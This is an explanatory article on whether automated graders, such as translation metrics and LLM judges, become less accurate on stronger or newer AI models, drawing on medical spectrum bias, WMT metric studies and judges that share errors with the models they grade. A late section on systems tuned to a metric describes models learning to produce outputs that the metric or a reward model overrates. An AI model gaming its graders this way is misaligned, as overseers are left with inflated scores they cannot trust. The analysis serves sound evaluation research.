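# Does automated grader accuracy fall on the outputs of stronger or newer AI models?

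## What is grader accuracy, and why could it change when the graded model changes?

An automated grader is a program that scores or accepts an AI model's outputs without a person reading them. The model that produced the outputs is the *graded model*. Developers depend on these graders because human grading is slow and expensive. A benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and a company may run it on many intermediate versions of a model before choosing one to release.

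Graders make mistakes, so careful users first check them against *reference labels*, which are trusted verdicts on the same outputs. These labels come from human experts, an answer key or running a program. The check can only use outputs from models that exist at the time. The grader later scores newer models too, but users often don't repeat the check because reference labels are expensive. The original check is then the only evidence that the newer models' scores are reliable.

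### Kinds of grader

The oldest kind of automated grader in wide use is the text metric, which compares an output with a human-written text. Machine translation relies heavily on text metrics. BLEU, from 2002, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, while later metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. Researchers validate a metric by asking people to rate translations from several systems and calculating how closely the metric's scores follow those ratings.

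An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that grades another model's output. Some judges mark one response at a time, and others pick the better of two. Researchers usually check a judge against human verdicts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two anonymous models. They estimated the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on comparisons between Alpaca-13B, a small model from 2023, and other models. A gap this large between judge and graded model is not unusual. Lee, Zeng and colleagues note that human annotation is costly, so researchers collect a *calibration set* (outputs with both reference labels and grader verdicts) in advance and don't update it.

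Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, such as the solution to a mathematics question, and compare it with a key. Test suites run a program that the model wrote and accept it if every test passes. Both can err, although they look more objective than an LLM judge. A crude checker will reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and a test suite will pass a faulty program if no test triggers the bug. People find such mistakes by checking a sample of the verdicts by hand or, for code, by running a larger set of tests.

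### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

In the simplest case, every output is either correct or wrong, and the grader either accepts or rejects it. If "positive" means that the output is correct, *sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The false rejection rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false acceptance rate is one minus specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are medical terms, and Feinstein, in *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits Yerushalmy with introducing both in 1947. In medicine "positive" means that the patient has the disease, and in some work on AI safety it means that the output breaks a rule. If "positive" meant that the output is wrong, the values of sensitivity and specificity would be swapped.

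Youden's J combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A grader with a J of 1 makes no errors, while one with a J of 0 accepts wrong outputs at the same rate as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. J is the same whichever class counts as positive.

There is a good reason to care about this particular combination. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is correct, the pass rate *y* that the grader reports will be, on average,

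y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x) = (1 − specificity) + J × x

So the reported pass rate is a linear function of the true one, with slope J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to comparisons between models. If two models truly differ by 10 points, a grader with a J of 0.79 will show a difference of 7.9 points, and a grader with a J of 0.46 will show 4.6. The reported rate is also too high for some models and too low for others. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overestimates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates any model above it.

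All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. Collot and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that it can fail if, for example, a judge prefers its own outputs or those of related models.

Many studies instead report raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and the reference label match. This measure is simple but easy to misread when one label is rare. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use it because, for a disease that affects 0.1% of people, a test that always comes out negative is right 99.9% of the time. Collot and colleagues give a less extreme example from their own work, using 1,000 responses of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while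 another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) even though it missed more violations, but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, but it also changes with the share of correct outputs, so it does not solve the problem.

Research on text metrics usually reports a different measure, system-level correlation. Researchers average the grader's scores and the human scores for each of several models, then calculate how closely the two sets of averages correlate. Because it uses averages, this correlation can be high even when the grader's individual verdicts are poor. Given enough outputs, a grader with J of 0.3 would put ten models in the right order, provided it had the same sensitivity and specificity on all ten. The correlation can also drop when the grader hasn't changed, because the models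 being compared are close in quality (range restriction).

### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers recognized decades ago that a test's accuracy in one group may not hold in another. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to learn why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. They identified two faults that could inflate sensitivity and specificity: failing to keep the reading of the test independent of the diagnosis, and studying too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. The second fault became known as *spectrum bias*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because they regard the variation in accuracy between patient groups as real.

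Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes, for example, if some underlying quantity, such as fasting blood glucose, is above a cut-off. Any measurement of that quantity contains error, which often leads a test to misclassify people close to the cut-off but not those far from it. A test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this in two populations, each with 20% of people ill. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when everyone fell along a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when the healthy and the ill formed two well-separated groups.

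*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared two ways of detecting *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in patients with indigestion from Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists examined stained slices of stomach lining under a microscope, and a DNA test served as the reference. The biopsies followed one protocol, and the same experienced pathologists read them. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal, a sensitivity of 96.2%, and 63 of 95 in Mozambique, or 66.3%.

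They suggest this is because the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. This evidence is indirect because nobody could grade the density of infections the pathologists missed. The DNA test also differed between the countries, using frozen tissue in one and paraffin-embedded tissue in the other. The researchers reply that if the Mozambican version missed some infections, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

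One way to think about such results is that the test has a fixed detection threshold, and its sensitivity is just the share of patients who exceed it. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, using a hypothetical tuberculosis test modelled on a tongue swab. They estimate that the same test would find 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people who report a cough and 68% among people who seek care for symptoms.

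### The same effect in a grader

In grading, outputs correspond to the patients and subtle errors to mild infections. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct outputs. It catches 95% of blatant errors, such as an answer to a different question, but only 40% of subtle ones, such as a sign error halfway through a long derivation. Suppose also that an old model's errors are mostly blatant and a new model's are mostly subtle.

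| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant errors, as a share of all errors | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84 | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51 |
| J | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Reported pass rate if 60% of outputs are correct | 63.4% | 76.6% |

The grader is unchanged, but its J has fallen by two fifths. The drop is in specificity because errors are the negatives here, whereas in medicine the diseased are the positives, so sensitivity falls instead. In the bottom row, two models that are right equally often appear 13 points apart because the grader marks more of the new model's errors as correct.

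Raw agreement can stay the same even when the grader misses a larger share of errors. If the old model is right 60% of the time and the new model 90%, the grader agrees with the reference labels on 90.6% of each model's outputs. It misses about half of the new model's errors, compared with a sixth of the old model's, but the new model makes fewer errors, so the two changes cancel.

The percentages are invented. Whether stronger models make subtler errors has to be tested, and the effect would be reversed if their errors were cruder. A new model might also reach correct answers in ways that the grader handles badly, which would lower the grader's sensitivity.

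If we record only whether each output in this example is "correct" or "wrong", the grader shows *differential error*, meaning that its error rate depends on which model produced the output, even after accounting for whether the output is correct. The old figures of 95% and 40% still hold for the new model once we also record whether each error is blatant or subtle, but it is hard to know which features of an output to record.

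### Four changes that look alike

The statement "the judge was less accurate on the new model" can mean several things, and the changed mix of errors in the table is only one of them.

Raw agreement can also change because the share of correct outputs changes. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on every model. Its raw agreement is 90.5% on a model that is right 30% of the time, and 83% on a model that is right 80% of the time. J is 0.75 in both cases, so the apparent decline is an artefact of the measure. When Lee and colleagues correct a judge's scores with a calibration set, they allow the share of correct outputs to differ between that set and the new data, but assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They justify this assumption on the grounds that both use the same judge and prompt. The table shows why that is not enough, since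 the grader there is also the same throughout.

The share and the mix can also change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues ran another simulation in which they shifted the whole population along the scale so that fewer people were ill, and sensitivity fell while specificity rose. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about one in three of which showed a significant association between how common the disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Something similar is plausible for AI models. A model that gets more answers right has probably stopped making its most obvious mistakes first, though that is a guess until someone classifies the errors.

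Third, grader accuracy could change because the questions get harder. Developers replace benchmarks as models outgrow them, so a new model often faces harder questions than the old one did, and a grader may be less accurate on hard questions whichever model answers them. Giving both models the same questions only partly solves this, because a weak model fails both easy and hard questions, while a strong model fails mostly hard ones. The grader's specificity on the strong model is therefore still measured mostly on hard questions. It is fairer to compare specificity on the questions that both models got wrong.

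Finally, the grader itself may have changed. A company can update the model behind an LLM judge, or someone can edit the prompt, move a threshold or add tests. Running the current grader again on the old outputs will expose this. A subtler version occurs when the grader knows where an output came from, and here medicine offers a warning. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smears from 1,781 women. In routine reading, the smear test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% among women who came for screening, against 93% and 60% among women at a clinic to which doctors had referred them after an abnormal smear. That looks like a large spectrum effect. But the routine readers knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the same smears without it, the figures were 75% and 92% for screening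 and 89% and 77% for the clinic. Part of the gap had come from the readers. (The blind reading also used two pathologists and an expert to settle disagreements, so blinding may not account for all of the improvement.)

In the blind figures, J is almost the same in the two settings (0.67 and 0.66), although specificity differs by 15 points. Readers of a study that reported only J would miss such a shift, which matters to anyone who cares more about false acceptance than about false rejection.

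### Stronger and newer

A *stronger* model is one that does better according to the reference labels, and a *newer* model is one released later. Newer models are often stronger, but a small model released this year can be weaker than a large one from last year. Strength and newness could also lower grader accuracy for different reasons. A stronger model's remaining errors may be subtle, or its correct answers may go beyond what an LLM judge can verify. A newer model's outputs may have a style that was absent when someone built or trained the grader, or its developer may have trained it against similar graders and so taught it to produce outputs that they rate highly.

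Elie and Coste faced a similar problem with the smear test. Smoking, European origin and educational level each seemed to affect its accuracy when analyzed separately, but none still seemed to once the analysis included infection with human papillomavirus, age and the setting of the test. A model's release date could likewise seem to affect grader accuracy but have no effect of its own once the analysis includes strength and style. Comparing successive flagship models from one company cannot settle this, because the newer models are also stronger. The comparison needs to include weak new models and strong old ones, all answering the same questions under one fixed grader.

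## Do translation metrics stop tracking human judgement among the best systems?

Machine translation researchers have checked automated graders against human judgement for longer than almost anyone else in AI. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual competition for these graders, called metrics, since 2007. The organizers validate the metrics on that year's translation systems, which are the graded models here. In the 2019 results, metrics seemed to fail on the best systems.

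### The 2019 result

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 systems across 18 language pairs. It measured system-level correlation with Pearson's r, which is 1 if the metric's averages rise in a straight line with the human averages, 0 if the two have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

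With every system included, the best metrics had correlations with human scores above 0.95 in several language pairs. The organizers then recalculated the correlations using only the top n systems by human score, for smaller and smaller n. For English–German, BLEU's correlation was 0.969 across all the systems, below 0.5 for the best ten, and below zero for the best six or four. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlations for the standard metrics clearly fell towards zero or a negative value. The correlations for most of the newer metrics fell similarly, but the correlation for BERTr, which compares numerical representations of words in context, fell less and stayed positive.

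Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings are sound, BLEU is no longer reliable for judging the best systems. This would matter because developers mostly use metrics to compare systems that are already good. But correlations with human ratings did not fall sharply for some language pairs, including English–Czech and English–Russian, and for English–Chinese they rose as the weaker systems were removed. Some metrics that work without a human translation also did better among the top systems in German–English, English–Kazakh and Russian–English. The organizers noted that their estimates get noisier as fewer systems are included, and that even people find it hard to rank the strongest systems.

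### A fairer test

A year later, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the same data. They first checked whether the decline appeared where translation quality was highest. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human translators, so if metrics fail on strong systems, the correlation should fall sharply in all four. It fell for German–English and English–German, stayed about the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far worse than a human translator.

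Another weakness of the 2019 method is that as n shrinks, the remaining systems get better but also fewer. Mathur and colleagues separated these two changes with a rolling window. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation for the worst four, then moved the window up one system at a time, recalculating the correlation until they reached the best four. They did the same with windows of eight. Every window contains the same number of systems, so a metric that gets worse on strong systems should show lower correlations towards the top.

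They found no consistent trend with system quality in any language pair. With windows of four systems, the correlations varied widely. In German–English, BLEU and chrF (a metric that compares sequences of characters) correlated perfectly with human judgement on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, even though the two windows share three systems. The correlation for ESIM, a neural metric trained on human ratings, moved in the opposite direction. Larger windows gave steadier correlations, but still showed no trend.

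Mathur and colleagues say that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few for this method to settle whether metrics work as well on strong systems as on weaker ones. But they did show that a small set of similar systems can produce a low correlation anywhere in the ranking, so a low correlation among the top four is weak evidence of a problem specific to strong systems.

### Range restriction

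Range restriction lowers a metric's correlation with human scores when the systems being compared are similar in quality, even if the metric has not changed. Suppose a metric's score is a linear function of the human score plus a random error whose typical size is the same for all systems. When the systems differ less in quality, the error accounts for more of the variation in metric scores, so the correlation is lower.

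A standard formula gives the size of this effect. Let r be the correlation across the full set of systems, and let u be the standard deviation of human scores in the narrower set divided by their standard deviation in the full set. The correlation in the narrower set is then

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

This follows from splitting the variance of the metric's scores into two parts. Across the full set, a share r² comes from quality and 1 − r² comes from error. Narrowing the set multiplies the quality part by u² and leaves the error part unchanged. The new share from quality is r²u² / (r²u² + 1 − r²), and its square root is r′. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, r′ is about 0.53.

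The formula assumes that the same straight line holds at every level of quality and that the metric's errors are equally large on good and bad systems. It also assumes that the narrower set was chosen by human score alone, which is true of the top n systems in the 2019 analysis. It gives the correlation for a large population, and the correlation in a small sample can be very different. If four systems are drawn at random from a population where the true correlation is 0.53, and both sets of scores follow bell curves, their correlation will be negative about 18% of the time. So a metric with a correlation of 0.9 overall can easily have a negative correlation among a few systems of similar quality, even if its errors on them are no larger than on other systems.

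### Outliers

The same effect works in reverse when a set contains a few systems that are much worse than the rest. Almost any metric will notice that a terrible system is terrible, and this can produce a high correlation by itself. Mathur and colleagues looked for such outliers using the human scores. They measured each system's distance from the median and removed those that were unusually far away, judged against the median distance. (They avoided the mean and standard deviation because outliers distort both.)

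English–German had two outliers among 22 systems. In random samples of ten systems, every metric examined had a correlation with human judgement above 0.97 if the sample included the worst system. The table shows the metrics' correlations with and without both outliers. The last column applies the range restriction formula with u = 0.35, the value that reproduces the fall in BLEU's correlation.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Formula, u = 0.35 |
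| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

For the first five metrics, which all compare the translation with a human one, the formula comes within 0.03 of the real figure. That is roughly what we would expect if each metric were equally accurate on all the systems. The check is only rough, because 0.35 was fitted rather than measured from the human scores. The figure for a different implementation of BLEU also fell much further than the formula predicts, from 0.92 to 0.42.

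Range restriction alone cannot explain the result for YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the original text instead, because it can shrink a correlation but not remove it. YiSi-2 correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were almost unrelated to quality, so anyone who saw only the figure of 0.92 would have wrongly thought it a good metric.

Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one weak system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation with human judgement from 0.83 to 0.97. In English–Russian, removing a single system raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

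Low correlations among similar systems matter even though they result from range restriction and not from a less accurate metric. A developer choosing between two close systems needs more accuracy than the metric has. Mathur and colleagues compared pairs of systems across all the language pairs. When the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, people still judged one system to be better in half of the system pairs. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to three points, people found no significant difference in more than half. Even at three to five points, people judged about a quarter of the system pairs to be of similar quality. Most published papers at the time reported improvements of one or two points.

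### Good translations with low scores

There is evidence that the metric's errors can depend on what kind of system produced the translation. The discussion so far has assumed that they are the same for every system.

BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human scores for English–German and German–English changed every year between 2006 and 2016. The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because BLEU gave low scores to strong rule-based systems, an early type that applied grammar rules and dictionaries. *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) describes the likely reason, which earlier researchers had identified. The statistical systems that replaced rule-based ones learned from large collections of human translations. They tend to choose the words and word order that human translators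 use, so their output overlaps more with the human translation that BLEU uses for comparison. A rule-based system can express the same meaning in other words and get a lower score.

BLEU scored the older kind of system too low, and its correlation with human scores recovered as those systems disappeared. This is differential error, but it doesn't suggest that newer systems are harder to grade.

Human translations provide a more worrying example. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to mark every error in translations from the 2020 WMT competition. Their scoring scheme, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), gives one penalty point for most minor errors, five for most major errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. For English–German, the human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 penalty points per segment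 (usually a sentence), and the machine translations between 2.02 and 2.99.

The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how well metrics ranked the systems. Tau is the number of system pairs a metric orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. When the researchers added human translations to the set, average tau across metrics fell from 0.637 to 0.123 for English–German, and from 0.443 to 0.159 for Chinese–English.

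If we ignore ties, we can use these averages to estimate roughly how many pairs the metrics ordered correctly. English–German had seven machine systems, which make 21 pairs, and a tau of 0.637 means that the average metric ordered about 17 of them correctly. Adding two human translations created 15 new pairs, and for tau to fall to 0.123, the average metric must have got about 12 of them wrong. For Chinese–English, where the researchers added one human translation to eight machine systems, it must have got about seven of the eight new pairs wrong. Metrics therefore usually ranked human translations below machine translations that professionals considered clearly worse.

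Range restriction can't explain the drop in correlation, because the human translations were better than all of the machine ones. Adding them widened the range of quality, which should have raised the correlations. The number of systems is very small, and with the human translations included, the correlations were not statistically distinguishable from zero. But agreement on individual segments, which is measured on far more data, also fell, from 0.228 to 0.161 for English–German and from 0.298 to 0.276 for Chinese–English.

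Differences in wording are again the probable cause. A metric that compares a translation with one human version will often give a low score to a second human version that is equally correct but phrased differently. Linguists had deliberately paraphrased one of the two added English–German translations as much as they could, which could have exaggerated the drop for that language pair. But the drop was also large for Chinese–English, which had no such paraphrase.

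The better translations here also had a different mix of errors. Mistranslations made up 53% of the penalty points for machine translations into German, compared with 36% for ordinary human translations. Additions, where the translator adds something that is not in the original, made up 1% for the machine translations and 8% for the human ones. Nobody has shown that this difference is what misled the metrics.

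The result also depends on who rates the translations. WMT's own ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from researchers and translators for English–German. With these ratings, adding human translations lowered tau only slightly for English–German (from 0.436 to 0.387) and raised it for Chinese–English (from 0.309 to 0.426). Professionals, unlike the WMT raters, ranked the human translations first in both language pairs, so a validation that used only the WMT ratings would not have revealed the problem.

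Human translations are relevant to stronger AI models because they are better than the output of the systems used to validate the metrics. Whether a stronger model causes the same problem probably depends on how it improves. Metrics may still work well if the model makes fewer mistakes but translates fairly literally, but they may not if it starts to rephrase freely, as a good human translator does.

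### Individual translations

All of these system-level studies are limited by their small number of systems. Comparing scores for individual translations gives researchers thousands of data points, and the evidence from these comparisons at first seems to contradict the 2019 result.

Fomicheva and Specia took 3,360 translations from the 2016 WMT competition and split them in half by human score. Every metric they tested correlated more strongly with human scores in the better half. The correlation for BLEU was 0.46 in the better half and 0.16 in the worse half. For Meteor, a metric that recognizes synonyms, it was 0.51 and 0.31. Part of the advantage came from translations identical to the human version, which these metrics always score correctly. Without those, the correlations in the better half fell to 0.36 for BLEU and 0.42 for Meteor, still higher than in the worse half.

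They suggest two reasons. Bad translations share so few words with the human version that the metric has little to measure. They also contain many kinds of error, and counting matching words doesn't show which ones do the most damage. In one pair of examples, a translation from Turkish had all the important words but not the grammar to connect them, while another left several words in Turkish. People rated the second much lower, but their BLEU scores were close, at 0.07 and 0.05. People also agreed less with each other when rating bad translations.

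Fomicheva and Specia warn that correlations within slices of the data can be misleading, particularly if scores vary more in one slice than another. They therefore also used a statistical method for measuring how closely two quantities are related at different levels, and again concluded that metrics do worse on poor translations. They also found that metrics were more accurate on newer, neural translation systems than on older, statistical ones, which they attribute to the different errors the two kinds make.

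*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with more recent data. It defined a high-quality translation in absolute terms, as one without any major error, rather than as one in the better half of a set. The better half in 2016 would have included many translations with obvious faults. In the 2022 and 2023 WMT sets the paper examined, expert raters found no errors in between 19% and 63% of the translations.

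Agrawal and colleagues also calculated correlations between metric and human scores among translations of the same text, which is what matters to someone choosing between them. Earlier studies usually pooled translations of many different texts, so a metric could do well just by giving lower scores to the texts that had been translated worse overall. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores, and checked that sample size did not explain the differences. These are some of their results for English–German in 2023.

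| Metric | Different texts pooled | Same text | Same text, high quality only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

xCOMET-XL and MetricX-23 are neural metrics of the same kind as COMET. GEMBA-MQM is an LLM judge, in which GPT-4 receives instructions to list the errors in a translation.

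Range restriction may explain part of the fall in the last column, since high-quality translations all have scores in a narrow band and many are exactly tied, but it can't explain all of it. COMET, xCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM start from almost the same correlation (0.46) and are subject to the same narrowing, so under the formula's assumptions their correlations should fall by about the same amount. Instead, COMET loses more than half of its correlation and GEMBA-MQM only a fifth. One plausible reason is that GEMBA-MQM counts errors and so can give two flawless translations the same score, whereas most metrics give slightly different scores to translations that people consider equal.

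Agrawal and colleagues tested whether 15 metrics could identify translations with no errors, which is sometimes all that developers need to know. Nine of the metrics did not score flawless translations near the top of their scale. Among the others, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-23 seldom accepted a flawed translation but rejected many flawless ones, while MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM accepted more of both. GEMBA-MQM had the best overall balance in every language pair.

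The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they covered translations of different quality. In 2016 most translations were mediocre, and metrics graded the good ones more accurately than the bad ones. By 2023 the good translations were often nearly perfect, and metrics could not reliably rank several good translations of the same text. Metrics may therefore have trouble only near the top of the quality scale, where the newest systems are.

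### Translations by large language models

Language models now do much of the translation once done by specialized systems, and they also serve as metrics, so a metric may overrate one model more than others. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, often reported no errors in GPT-4's translations when human raters had found some. This preference for their own output is a general problem with LLM judges.

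In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) tested 29 metrics in six Indian languages, partly on output from GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+. LLM judges followed human ratings more closely than the other metrics did, and DeepSeek-V3 did best on individual translations. Outliers remained a problem even though the study looked at individual translations instead of whole systems. The researchers found 20 or more in the Gujarati translations but none in Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, so a few extreme cases could partly explain why a metric's correlation differs between two languages. The ranking can help in choosing a metric, but it doesn't show whether that metric would be less accurate on a stronger model.

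*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer. Experts scored two disastrously translated passages 56.7 points lower than the rest, while COMET's score dropped by only 4.8%. Such compression doesn't necessarily affect rankings, but it makes a fixed pass mark risky. BLEU, by contrast, gave failing scores to nearly perfect translations that used different words from the published version. Each metric's correlation with expert scores also depended heavily on how much the translations varied in quality, which users are unlikely to know in advance. Because of this range restriction, a correlation from one set of translations is a poor guide to another unless their quality varies by a similar amount.

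*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, offers some clues about which errors metrics miss. It compared metric scores with human judgements and found that they mostly agreed, but the metrics did poorly at judging whether a paragraph is coherent, which words in a sentence matter most, and whether the level of formality is right. When one translation had crucial information missing or wrong, the metrics did not lower its score as much as the human scoring rules required.

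A fluent translation can easily contain mistakes like these, so they may make up a growing share of the errors as systems improve, which would result in spectrum bias. To confirm this, researchers would need to classify the errors of weak and strong systems on the same texts and measure how often a metric detects each type.

### Systems tuned on the metric

According to Agrawal and colleagues, developers use metrics to measure finished systems, but also to train them and to choose the highest-scoring of several translations of a text. The researchers warn that these additional uses can favour translations that score higher without being better.

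To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If a developer picks the highest-scoring candidate, it will tend to have both high quality and an error that raises its score. On average, only a share r² of the increase in score reflects better quality, where r is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates. With r = 0.46, close to the same-text figure for several metrics in the table, r² is 0.21, so if the selected translations scored 10 points higher, about 2 of those points would reflect better quality. With r = 0.25, the figure for xCOMET-XL on high-quality translations, less than 1 point would.

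These figures are only illustrative, since the correlations in the table are rank correlations and come from translations by different systems, not several attempts by one. But they show why the usual validation is not enough. If people checked the metric on systems whose developers never used it for selection, its errors there were as likely to be positive as negative. On the tuned system, the errors are mostly positive because the developer selected for them, so the metric overstates that system's quality relative to its competitors. Training on the metric could make this worse, because the system can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates. The same risk affects the reward models used to train language models.

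Tuning with one metric and reporting another is an obvious precaution, but it helps only to the extent that the two make different errors. When Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems, more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all four others. Those metrics are now old, and an LLM judge may have less in common with a neural metric than BLEU had with TER, which shared 80% of their errors. A developer can test the second metric by having people rate a sample of the system's translations from before and after tuning, then checking whether the metric's gain matches the gain in human ratings.

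## Can a judge grade a model that is more capable than itself?

An LLM judge often has no answer key, so to grade a response to a physics question, it must solve the question itself or follow the response closely enough to notice a mistake. If the question is too hard for the judge, it may reject a correct response because its own answer is different, or accept a wrong response because the judge made the same mistake. Both problems could get worse as the graded model improves, because a stronger model solves more of the questions the judge can't, and the mistakes it still makes are mostly on questions that are also hard for the judge.

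### Shared mistakes

The risk of accepting wrong answers depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

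More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The reason is uncertain. Strong models may have come to reason alike, but they also fail mostly on hard questions, some of which may have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and either could make their errors match.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked every other model's answers by whether they matched the judge's. Each judge scored weaker models too high, especially those from its own company, and stronger models too low. This is an extreme case because the judge's own answers served as the key. An ordinary judge reads the response, and a clear argument there might lead it to an answer it wouldn't have found alone.

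*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a setup closer to ordinary use, in which the judge answers the question first and then grades responses against its own answer. This made judges much better at catching wrong responses when their own answer was right, but they tended to penalize correct responses when it was wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and grades two models using its own answers as the key. When the judge and a graded model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The weaker model answers 60 questions correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. The stronger model answers 90 correctly, including the judge's 80 and 10 that the judge gets wrong.

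| | 60% model | 90% model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong, rejected | 28 | 4 |
| Reported score | 72% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The measured gap is 14 points, compared with a true gap of 30, and J falls by more than half, mostly because specificity falls. All of the 90% model's errors are on questions that the judge also got wrong, so the judge can catch an error only when it and the model chose different wrong options. Raw agreement hardly changes, at 88% for the weaker model and 84% for the stronger one.

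The problem gets worse for models at or above the judge's level. A model that is right on exactly the same 80 questions as the judge would score 92%, which is higher than the 90% model's score. A perfect model would score only 80%, because the judge would mark it wrong on every question the judge had missed. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly with the judge's, but the example shows how scores can rise with quality up to the judge's level and then fall.

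### Accurate judges can produce wrong rankings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge can rank models in the exact reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose each question has two options, and every graded model is right wherever the judge is right. A model is then wrong only where the judge is also wrong, and both choose the same wrong option, so the judge accepts all of the model's errors. The judge also rejects the model's correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a model that is 85% accurate would score 95%, and a model that is 95% accurate would score 85%.

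They found a milder version of this in real data. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the order of the top ten models. The number of errors alone doesn't explain this, because an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, kept the order almost intact. Random errors lower all models' scores similarly, while errors that the judge shares with the models help some and hurt others.

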